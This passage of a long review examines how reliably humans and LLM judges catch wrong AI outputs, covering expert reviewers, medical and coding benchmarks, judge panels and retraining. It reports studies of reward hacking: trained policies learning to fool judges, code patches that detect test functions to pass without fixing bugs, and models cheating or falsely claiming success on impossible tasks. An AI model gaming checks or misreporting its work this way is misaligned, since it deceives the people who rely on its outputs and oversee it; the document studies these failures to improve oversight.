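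Neither side measured how often people would approve the repaired policy's remaining errors. If half of the answers are right before training and reviewers approve 46.7% of the wrong ones, approved errors make up about 23% of all answers. In the original experiment, this share rose to about 35%. If the repaired policy is right 70% of the time and reviewers still approve 46.7% of its errors, the share falls to 14%. If they approve 70.2% of its errors, it falls only to 21%. In that case, users would receive slightly fewer approved errors than before training, but reviewers would catch a much smaller share of the policy's errors.

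An experiment to decide between them could train four policies from the same model with the same instructions. Each policy would get either the full or the shortened story, and its reward model would get either the story or no story. Reviewers who did not know which policy wrote each answer would then judge the answers using the full story. If the false-accept rate rose even when both the policy and the reward model had the full story, that would support the broader claim by Wen and colleagues. If it rose only when information was missing, the critics would be right that the setup was the main cause.

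A policy that is right 70% of the time would need about 570 questions to produce 170 wrong answers, and more if the comparison uses only questions that both versions got wrong. Each policy also needs several training runs. Repeating the APPS experiment with complete problem descriptions and a higher limit on program length would be a useful second test, because even the critics expect much of that effect to remain.

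### Experts make similar mistakes

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee a low false-accept rate. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries, though the models involved were much weaker than today's. In more recent tests, specialists have checked harder material.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in long, AI-written research reports. The specialists posed the questions in their own fields, then chose the reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others, and 120 of these contained planted errors. Specialists had to pass this hidden test to receive full pay.

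The specialists misjudged 56 of the hidden claims and were right on only 60.8%, although they reported high confidence. Only 23 of the hidden claims were sound, so at least 33 of the mistakes were planted errors that specialists accepted. They therefore accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors. A specialist who rejected every claim would have been right 84% of the time. Faults in the answer key do not explain the result, because the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the answers once the researchers revealed how they had made the hidden claims.

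The specialists then rechecked the claims over three rounds, each time with verdicts and reasons from a stronger AI verifier. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. No comparison group rechecked the claims without AI, so some of this gain may have come from the rechecking itself.

In the first of these rounds, specialists who were initially wrong accepted the verifier's correct verdict 80% of the time. Those who were initially right kept their answer 83% of the time when the verifier was wrong. But when the specialist and the verifier were both initially wrong, as on 11% of the claims, no specialist found the right answer. An auditor therefore also needs to measure the errors that experts and their AI assistant share.

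AI advice can also make experts less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

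This comparison cannot show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because the higher figures include the benefit of correct advice. To measure the effect of wrong suggestions alone, an auditor needs experts to judge comparable cases without suggestions. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they would be in a good system, and the review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

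*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found a similar risk with real model outputs. The models' suggested diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

Researchers can also ask experts to check a checker. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed 12 people with teaching experience an LLM judge's scores for teaching videos and its reasons for them. The researchers had changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told participants that the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. If one altered and one unaltered score were picked at random, participants' ratings would identify the altered one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

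This test was probably easier than real use, because the researchers left out errors that people could not verify from the video. Only nine of the 26 planted errors were scores that were too high, so the test provides little evidence of how often people would let undeserved praise through.

Experts do catch some fabrications. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes found one that described procedures nobody had performed, including fitting a splint. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One fabrication is too few to estimate a false-accept rate, but this case contrasts with the research claims, some of which take hours to check.

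### When the expert is wrong and the model is right

Experts' own mistakes can also make a correct answer look wrong, as they did for GPT-6 Astra in the physics test by Chandra and colleagues. After the experts corrected their solutions, all the disputed answers turned out to be right, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

The problems would take a leading specialist about a day or less, and the experts who contributed them knew their fields well and had plenty of time. Even so, the experts were not reliable enough to judge a model that makes so few mistakes. The test graded only final answers, so it does not show whether experts would have found errors in the model's reasoning.

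Ansari and colleagues found many more faults in benchmarks written by experts. They examined 156 apparent model errors on three such benchmarks and attributed only 15 to the model and 137 to faulty questions or reference solutions. In one of the three, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, at least 86 of the 202 questions (43%) were defective. Many of these faults were ambiguities or missing assumptions rather than wrong answers.

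If the answer key is wrong, the auditor records a false accept whenever a reviewer approves the right answer. This happens more often as the model improves, so the measured false-accept rate can rise after training even if no reviewer has been misled.

Before counting a disputed verdict as a mistake, the auditor should ask another expert to compare the two solutions without knowing which one came from the answer key. Huang and colleagues used this kind of blind comparison when their AI verifier disagreed with SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims. They first checked whether the benchmark's evidence supported its label, then sent the remaining disagreements to experts. This raised the verifier's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%, but the review could not have lowered the estimate because it covered only disagreements.

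## Tests in medicine, software and safety research

To find out whether a checker does worse where errors are costly, an auditor has to compare its performance on severe and ordinary errors.

### Testing by severity

Someone who knows the field sorts the test cases by potential harm before the checker scores them. The auditor then adds severe cases and reports the false-accept and true-accept rates at each severity level.

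The auditor should choose the extra cases without using the checker's verdicts, because experts who review only the answers a judge flagged as unsafe can't find the unsafe ones it passed. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) avoids this mistake. In a first set of 120 answers from medical AI models, an LLM judge called 44% unsafe and clinicians called 6.7% unsafe. The researchers then chose 72 more answers according to how they had prompted the model, favouring cases with missing information and prompts that forced it to commit to an answer. The judge caught seven of the eight answers in this set that clinicians considered unsafe. With so few unsafe answers, its true detection rate could be from about half to nearly 100%.

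A checker's rate of missed dangers should also be calculated as a share of the dangerous cases, not of all cases. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot conversations with those of clinicians. In 4.5% of all pairs of ratings, a clinician reported a high potential for harm and GPT-4o didn't. Because the clinician saw no such danger in many of the pairs, GPT-4o must have missed more than 4.5% of the cases that clinicians rated as dangerous.

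### Planted errors in patient records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six LLM judges on the work of AI agents that look up test results and order treatment in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri started with 193 logs of correct work, made 416 copies with one planted error each, and used fixed rules to rate each error's potential harm on a four-level scale. The rules put a tenfold overdose at the highest level and a tenfold underdose at the second highest.

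When the judges had the full log, they distinguished the most severe errors from correct work better than they did other errors. Discrimination was 0.16 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.24). The kind of error may explain this difference better than its severity does, so the 0.16 may not show that the fault is milder where stakes are high. Nine of the 12 most severe errors were overdoses, and the judges were good at spotting wrong doses in general. The study's figures imply that they missed underdoses as often as overdoses, in four of 54 verdicts each. No clinician reviewed the severity levels, and with only 12 errors at the highest level, a judge that caught them all could still miss up to about 22% of such errors.

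All four missed overdoses came from one judge, MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine. It also did worse overall than Gemma 3, a general model of the same size.

Most judges missed 18 errors from the top two levels of harm, and in all 18 the agent had reported a value that contradicted the patient's record. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 mistaken "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge mentioned the contradiction but still passed the work. Noticing an error and treating it as serious are evidently separate abilities. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared LLM judges with clinicians on whether medical chatbot answers were complete. Its results similarly suggest that giving judges examples helps them notice omissions but not judge how serious they are.

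A high detection rate for severe errors can also be meaningless. When the judges received only the agent's final answer, they flagged 89% of the most severe errors. These errors didn't change the final answer, so the judges saw the same text for the faulty and correct versions. The rate was high because they flagged so much work, including 56% of all correct work. An auditor who tested only severe errors, without matched correct cases, would have mistaken the 89% for a good result.

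The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check before placing an order.

### A wrong verdict or a bad rubric

Many medical questions have no short correct answer to check against, so developers often train models with rubrics. An answer can then score too high because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important.

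In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested separately for wrong verdicts and faulty rubrics. They checked the training judge's verdicts against those of a panel of three stronger models on the same answers and rubrics. They checked the rubrics by having the stronger models compare answers with and without the rubrics.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge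 reached its best score at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required statement without making it, or covered the right topic without making the right claim. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to name a drug interaction and warn against taking the two drugs together, a judge might credit an answer that names the interaction but omits the warning.

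A stronger judge did not correct for the rubrics' flaws. After training with the strong judge, the panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

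The way the rubrics assign credit may explain this. All their weights were positive, so the reward for an answer is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 if not. A dangerous sentence that no criterion covers costs nothing. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and less than 9% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became longer and contained more false claims.

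Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational. They trained only one policy per setting, and the panel may share some of the training judge's errors. They also didn't grade errors by harm, so the study shows that the fault occurs in medicine but not that it is worse for dangerous errors.

They found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured the probability the same policy gave those answers without the rubric. This probability closely followed the panel's scores during training, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and levelled off or fell when the weak judge's policy stopped improving. The method can reveal when training has stopped teaching the policy to meet the rubric, but it can't detect a bad rubric.

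### Requests for false medical information

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models go along with medical requests that rest on a false premise. A typical request would be to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for the same drug. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 complied with all 50 such requests, although earlier tests had shown that they could match the brand names to the generic ones.

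The researchers then told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first. With these instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 300 examples raised its refusal rate for false requests about cancer drugs from 12% to 100%, but the fine-tuned model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests.

The models are now old, and the study tests models rather than checkers. An auditor can adapt it by giving a checker two replies to each request with a false premise, one that complies and one that corrects the premise. The test also needs legitimate requests, each with a good answer and a needless refusal. Without these, a checker that always rewards refusals would get a perfect score.

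Such a test should also record how harmful the compliant replies are. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), models received false information about a case, and clinicians rated the harm of their replies separately from correctness. The clinicians put 38% of 89 tasks in the most harmful category and classed another 46% as wrong but with low or moderate potential for harm. A checker that scored only correctness would treat both groups alike. This study also tests models rather than checkers.

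### Software tests that pass wrong fixes

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested whether a language model could write patches that passed a task's tests without fixing the bug. The 49 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the developers' own fix to see whether the two behaved differently.

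On 11 of the 49 tasks (22%), Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix. An earlier version of the audit reported a rate of over 28%, a figure Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey, but on three of those tasks the patches counted as wrong were the real fix. One of the genuine exploits checked which function had called it and behaved differently only when it was one of the two test functions.

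The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the rate to about 58%. The rate counts any difference in behaviour, and some may be harmless. On about 22% of the tasks, the difference appeared on an input that the bug report describes. The attacker also had access to part of the developers' fix, which a policy in training wouldn't have. Without it, the overall rate fell to 32%. These figures measure what the tests allow, so they don't predict how often a policy would exploit them.

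Rajan also examined patches used to train a public coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Among 873 whose code differed from the reference fix, 19% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. A model reviewed the patches that gave different results and classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes. No person checked its classifications, and a second model's would have given a higher figure.

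Some of these wrong fixes could do much more harm than others. One removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 components that a program uses to read different file formats. Both passed the tests. Rajan didn't group the errors by severity, so the audit doesn't show whether tests are more likely to miss the dangerous ones.

A failed attack doesn't show that a checker is reliable. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, an AI agent failed to fool any of 61 graders. But when Rajan corrupted correct results and submitted them, five of 40 graders accepted at least one clearly wrong result. One gave full marks to a table with invalid values in place of the answers, because it checked only the number of rows and the minimum value.

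Stricter tests can also reject good work. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the wrong patches, and 62% of the tests that gave a clear result also rejected the correct fix. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a larger project whose strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Before that evaluation, its researchers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of 500 tasks because the tests required details specific to the reference fix. A patch that fails a stricter test may therefore be correct, so auditors should run every new test on the correct fix first.

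### A judge that flags too much

LLM judges sometimes err in the opposite direction. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, trained a language model to pose as a customer and get a flight-booking agent to break company rules. Getting the agent to break the most severe of the 20 rules earned up to eight times the reward for a minor one. For four of the rules, an LLM judge helped decide during training whether the agent had broken them.

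Two of the researchers later labelled 208 cases involving those four rules and disagreed on one. Of the other 207, the judge reported violations in 77% and the researchers in 20%.

| Rule | Severity | Share of the judge's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Get the user's confirmation before changing anything | Critical | 0% |
| Keep internal pricing codes private | High | 18% |
| Suggest a return flight where appropriate | Low | 12% |
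| Mention premium options | Low | 65% |

The judge missed only four of 42 real violations, a false-accept rate of about 10%. But it also passed only 44 of the 165 cases in which the agent had followed the rule, a true-accept rate of 27%. Its discrimination, the difference between these two rates, was therefore only 0.17, and it caught so many violations largely because it flagged most of the cases it saw.

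The model posing as a customer earned a reward for each false flag. Under one training method, the judge's flags on the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, and a rule-based check confirmed none of them. A judge that is too strict with the booking agent gives undeserved rewards to a model trained to find violations, so auditors need to know whose reward depends on a verdict before they decide which kind of error matters more. Weighting rewards by severity may have made the problem worse, because false flags on the critical rule earned the largest rewards.

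The 0% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the agent hardly ever made, changed or cancelled a booking, so it had few opportunities to break the confirmation rule. The result shows that the judge raised false alarms, but not whether it would catch a real violation. The four rules also differ in many ways besides severity, and the people who checked the judge had co-written the study. When Mishra and colleagues scored all the rules with fixed checks instead, the best customer models exposed violations of 55% of the rules rather than 60%, and the ranking of the methods didn't change.

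### When AI does the safety research

Approving a wrong safety assessment can be a checker's most harmful mistake, because developers may then release a dangerous system. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. They argue that this could produce convincing but badly wrong assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

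Nobody can safely test a powerful system by letting it try to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge what it implies. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed. If developers train agents on that judgment, the agents learn to produce research that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. In most fields, later results would expose these errors, but in safety research, developers may release the system before that happens.

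Suppose a body of research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Eight obvious errors and 16 subtle ones remain. The subtle share has risen from 20% to 67%, but the total has fallen from 100 to 24. A higher share of subtle errors therefore doesn't by itself make the research less reliable. The danger is greater if training also teaches agents to make more subtle errors, or if readers trust the approved research more than they should.

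Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Agents may make mistakes that no human would, use arguments that people can't follow, or produce so much work that reviewers have to rush.

Individually sound studies could still lead to a bad overall assessment. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if they all relied on one assumption with a 5% chance of being false, and were all wrong whenever it was false, the chance that all ten were wrong would be at least 5%.

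The direct evidence for the argument is limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite false proofs that look convincing, agents that oversell unfinished work, and developers' own tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These cases show that models make such errors, but people caught them, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The experiments by Zhou and by Wen and colleagues support the claim about training more directly, because checkers accepted more wrong answers after a policy was trained on a flawed reward. Those experiments used mathematics, reading questions and programming, where answer keys exist.

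Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the argument on research itself, using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or completed projects whose results the agents haven't seen. They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The researchers would record the type and severity of the errors the second team missed. These proposals have no results yet.

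### How few studies compare severe and ordinary errors

Of the studies here, only Ghafouri's compares how well a checker tells severe and ordinary errors from matched correct versions, and it has just 12 errors at the highest severity level. The results for suicide risk and company rules cover different levels of severity but lack matched correct versions. The preference data analysed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues mixes agreement with valid and invalid claims. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) includes tests with known errors across the range of severity in its list of critical tests for medical judges, because a failure in this area would do great harm and be hard to notice.

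A convincing comparison would need the same kind of error at different levels of severity. For example, an auditor could plant the same tenfold overdose in prescriptions for two drugs, one harmless at that dose and one harmful. Detecting a rise in the false-accept rate from 10% to 20% would take about 200 independent errors at each level of severity, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for human reviewers.

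## Independent answers and panels of checkers

A developer whose judge accepts too many wrong answers can change how the judge evaluates answers, add more judges or retrain the judge on its mistakes. Any of these may fix the errors that the first audit found but still fail when a policy is trained against the repaired judge. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, and each covered only one task or a few models.

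### Answering before comparing

An LLM judge usually reads a candidate answer and then decides whether it is right. Zhou had the judge write down its own answer first and accept the candidate only if the two matched. This cut the false-accept rate on the trained Qwen3 policy's wrong answers from 0.719 to 0.012. The judge could see the candidate in both cases. The judge with the 0.719 rate had already been told to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure, so asking for independent work wasn't enough.

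That test included only about 90 wrong answers. The repaired judge accepted one of them, so its true false-accept rate could be as high as 6%. In a larger test, with over 1,000 wrong answers, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, and a program compared the two. The judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training, 1.0% of those it gave after training, and 97% of the right answers.

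Some of the improvement may come from the judge having more room to work the problem out, rather than from its independence. Zhou capped the ordinary judge's replies at 256 tokens. In the experiments with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems without seeing the policy's answers could reason first and write up to 2,048 tokens.

### Why the judge's own error rate is a ceiling

Take only the questions that the policy got wrong, and let $s$ be the share of them that the judge solves correctly on its own. The judge accepts a wrong answer only if its own answer is the same. Its own answer must then be wrong too, which happens with probability $1-s$. If $m$ is the share of the judge's mistakes that match the policy's, the false-accept rate is

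$$F = (1-s)\,m \le 1-s$$

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so it could have made the same mistake as the policy on at most 7% of them. The measured rate was 1.2%, which implies that about one in six of the judge's mistakes matched the policy's.

The bound assumes that the candidate doesn't influence the judge's answer. If it does, the judge's accuracy when working alone no longer limits its errors. An auditor can test for this, because a false-accept rate above $1-s$ shows that the judge isn't answering independently. The judge that Zhou told to recompute had a false-accept rate of 72%, while the bound was 7%.

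The bound is of little use unless the judge is good at the problems the policy gets wrong. These tend to be the hard ones, so the judge's average accuracy can be misleading. If a judge is right 93% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on these problems, the bound is 40%. Zhou's setup was unusually favourable because the policy had to answer without extended reasoning, which made the judge a much stronger solver than the policy. A developer training a frontier model at full strength may have no stronger solver to use as a judge.

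In Zhou's best-of-16 programming test, having a 1.7-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution first raised the judge-truth gap from 59 to 64 percentage points, because most of its solutions were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion-parameter judge unless it had to write a complete program first, which reduced its gap to 20 points. When the 8-billion-parameter judge assessed a single program instead of one selected from 16, its gap fell to zero, so an auditor who tested it only without selection would have thought the problem was solved.

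The judge's mistakes should also differ from the policy's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers accept more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resemble their own. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answering questions about medical images were especially likely to accept their own wrong answers, more than a general preference for their own output would explain. A judge from a different model family is therefore a better choice, though the ceiling holds even if the judge and the policy make all the same mistakes.

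Finally, the two answers have to be comparable. A program can compare two whole numbers, but two correct legal opinions may have almost no sentences in common. If another model checks whether they agree, its errors add to the judge's and the bound no longer applies.

### What to use for open-ended work

One substitute is to have the judge write its own full answer and use it as a reference. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks. Without a reference, all the judges accepted more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. Whether a judge could answer a question correlated only weakly with whether it correctly judged other models' answers to that question. Using the judge's own answer as a reference raised this correlation by an average of 0.35. This makes it easier to predict where a judge will be reliable, but it also makes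 the judge's own mistakes more likely to affect its verdicts.

A reference answer from an expert or a stronger model helps a judge avoid some of those mistakes. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that just adding a reference to the judge's prompt helps only modestly. It has the judge decide which of two answers is closer to the reference in content and quality.

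Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or to executable tests, but hasn't tried either. For a question about a drug, the judge could list the required warnings and the disqualifying errors before it reads the candidate answer. But an answer could include every warning and add a dangerous claim that the list doesn't cover. The medical rubrics studied by Mahmoud and colleagues failed this way, and no bound like the one for exact answers protects against it.

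### Why ten judges can share one mistake

If ten judges each accept 30% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten accept a given wrong answer is $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million.

Now suppose that a fifth of the wrong answers are especially convincing. Each judge accepts 90% of those and 15% of the rest, so each still accepts 30% of wrong answers overall. The ten judges now unanimously accept about $0.2 \times 0.9^{10}$, or 7%, of the wrong answers, which makes unanimous mistakes more than 10,000 times as common as before.

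The correlation between the judges' errors in this example is 0.43, which is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\rho$, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

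$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of $\rho = 0.39$ provide about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges.

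Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

Using copies of one model is even worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one copy, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

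### Do better models make more independent judges?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 130 models. Among models of similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

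Those models are now old, and the study shows a correlation without establishing its cause. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar pattern with newer judges, which had to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Independent votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
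|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges came from different companies, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of frontier and open-weight judges were barely correlated (0.07), so mixing the two kinds gave the most independent evidence.

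But it didn't give the best verdicts, because the weaker judges made more mistakes. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier judges lost most of their lead and the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the three frontier judges. The number of independent votes therefore helps a developer judge how much weight to give agreement, but choosing the panel still requires labelled examples.

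### Checking what the panel accepts

Rechecking only the answers on which judges disagree, as Clegg and colleagues propose, misses any error that all the judges accept. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small judges on factual claims, half of which contained an altered number. The judges unanimously accepted 20% of the false claims, so rechecking their disagreements against trusted references caught none of those errors.

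With the same three judges, rechecking every claim that the majority had *accepted* removed all the false accepts and needed about half as many reference-based verdicts as checking every claim. The panel still accepted only 58% of the true claims, because nobody rechecked its rejections.

An altered number is easy to spot with the source at hand, but the method also worked on 190 false scientific claims. A panel of larger models had accepted 44 of them, but accepted only two when given the abstracts of the relevant papers. When small judges used a crude search tool that often missed the evidence, they accepted fewer false claims (2%, down from 21%) but also fewer true ones (30%, down from 60%). That trade-off may be acceptable for high-stakes use if people can review the rejected claims.

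### Panels under training

The panels described above judged answers that had not been optimised against a judge. Zhou assembled a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges and required all three to accept an answer. After the policy had trained against the Qwen judge alone, the panel accepted 55% of its wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. In the run with the 55% figure, the panel accepted only about 64% of the right answers, so its approval was weak evidence of correctness.

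The judges' individual false-accept rates contributed more to the problem than the correlation between their errors. Training had raised those rates to 91%, 57% and 92%, so even if the errors had been independent, the three judges would have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers.

Using the panel as the training reward was worse. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy didn't improve. Zhou also proves that if the same kind of plausibility makes every judge more likely to accept an answer, changing the voting rule won't help, provided that an extra vote to accept never counts against the answer. The panel needs a member that checks something else, such as whether the program runs.

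Panels can still reduce mistakes that judges don't share. The five-judge jury described by Yue and Vance separated right from wrong answers better than its members did, though it kept their blind spot about former capitals.

### Retraining a judge on its mistakes

A developer can also collect wrong answers that fool the judge, label them as wrong and train the judge on them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li in which policies trained against LLM judges learned to earn the reward with meaningless or empty outputs. On one mathematics dataset, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

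The researchers searched for strings that fooled the judges, then retrained the judges on them. This prevented all eight such collapses across two datasets. False accepts during training fell from an average of 655 per run to 42. A few very bad runs inflated the earlier average, but the median also fell, from 168 to 40. When the researchers searched again, however, they found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

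The repair therefore worked against the policies in the experiment but not against a new search. The errors it addressed were also easy to recognise once someone had pointed them out. A judge can learn that an empty reply is never correct, but spotting a wrong step in a fluent proof requires mathematical knowledge. Retraining can also make a judge easier to exploit, as Lyu and colleagues found with one that became more accurate on ordinary answers.

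*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to find answers that fool a reward model, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data. The resulting reward models were harder to hack, whereas combining several reward models had earlier slowed hacking without preventing it.

*RubricArmor* (2026) applies the same idea to rubrics. An attacker writes an answer that earns full marks but contains a serious defect, a separate judge confirms the defect, and the system revises the rubric. If the judge misses the defect, the system doesn't revise the rubric.

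### The retest

Rescoring the old wrong answers is a useful first check, but a policy selected those answers for their effect on the old checker. The retest has to give a policy the chance to find new ones. It repeats the training test described earlier, with four changes:

1. Write new audit questions with a new hidden answer key, and keep both from everyone who works on the repair.
2. Before training, compare the error rates of the old and repaired checkers on the same answers.
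3. Train fresh copies of the original policy against the old checker as well as the repaired one.
4. Afterwards, search again for answers that fool the repaired checker, using a method that takes the repair into account.

The new key matters because developers can tune a repaired judge to the questions used to audit it. If they adjust the judge's instructions until it does well on 200 questions, its score on those questions no longer predicts how well it will do on others.

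Zhou ran much of this test on the judge that solves problems without seeing the candidate. When its verdicts were used as the reward, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, whereas the ordinary judge ended up accepting 89%. The fix also worked in three runs with a Gemma policy. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the new reward stopped the policy from learning to fool the judge but didn't make it better at mathematics.

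No failures in 380 cases puts the false-accept rate below about 1%, which is far from enough if one error in 10,000 would be intolerable. The runs were also short, and Zhou trained only against the version that hides the candidate from the judge. The version that shows the judge the candidate while it writes its own answer needs a separate training test, because a policy might learn to write solutions that lead the judge to copy them.

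An auditor should also check which correct answers the repaired checker rejects. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will reject every correct answer to a question it can't solve. If the policy gets some reward for saying "I don't know", it may learn to refuse such questions, as Yue and Vance's models did with questions about former capitals.

A panel that passes a test for shared errors can become unreliable when the claims change. Zhou and Lin started with a panel that had passed their test on one kind of false claim, then gradually replaced those claims with other kinds. By the end, the panel was accepting up to 43% of the false claims, and only a new labelled sample could reveal the decline.

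## Adding a critic or a debate

A judge that answers the question first is limited by its own ability, and the members of a panel can all make the same mistake. Another fix is to help a weak judge by rewarding a stronger model for finding faults in the answer.

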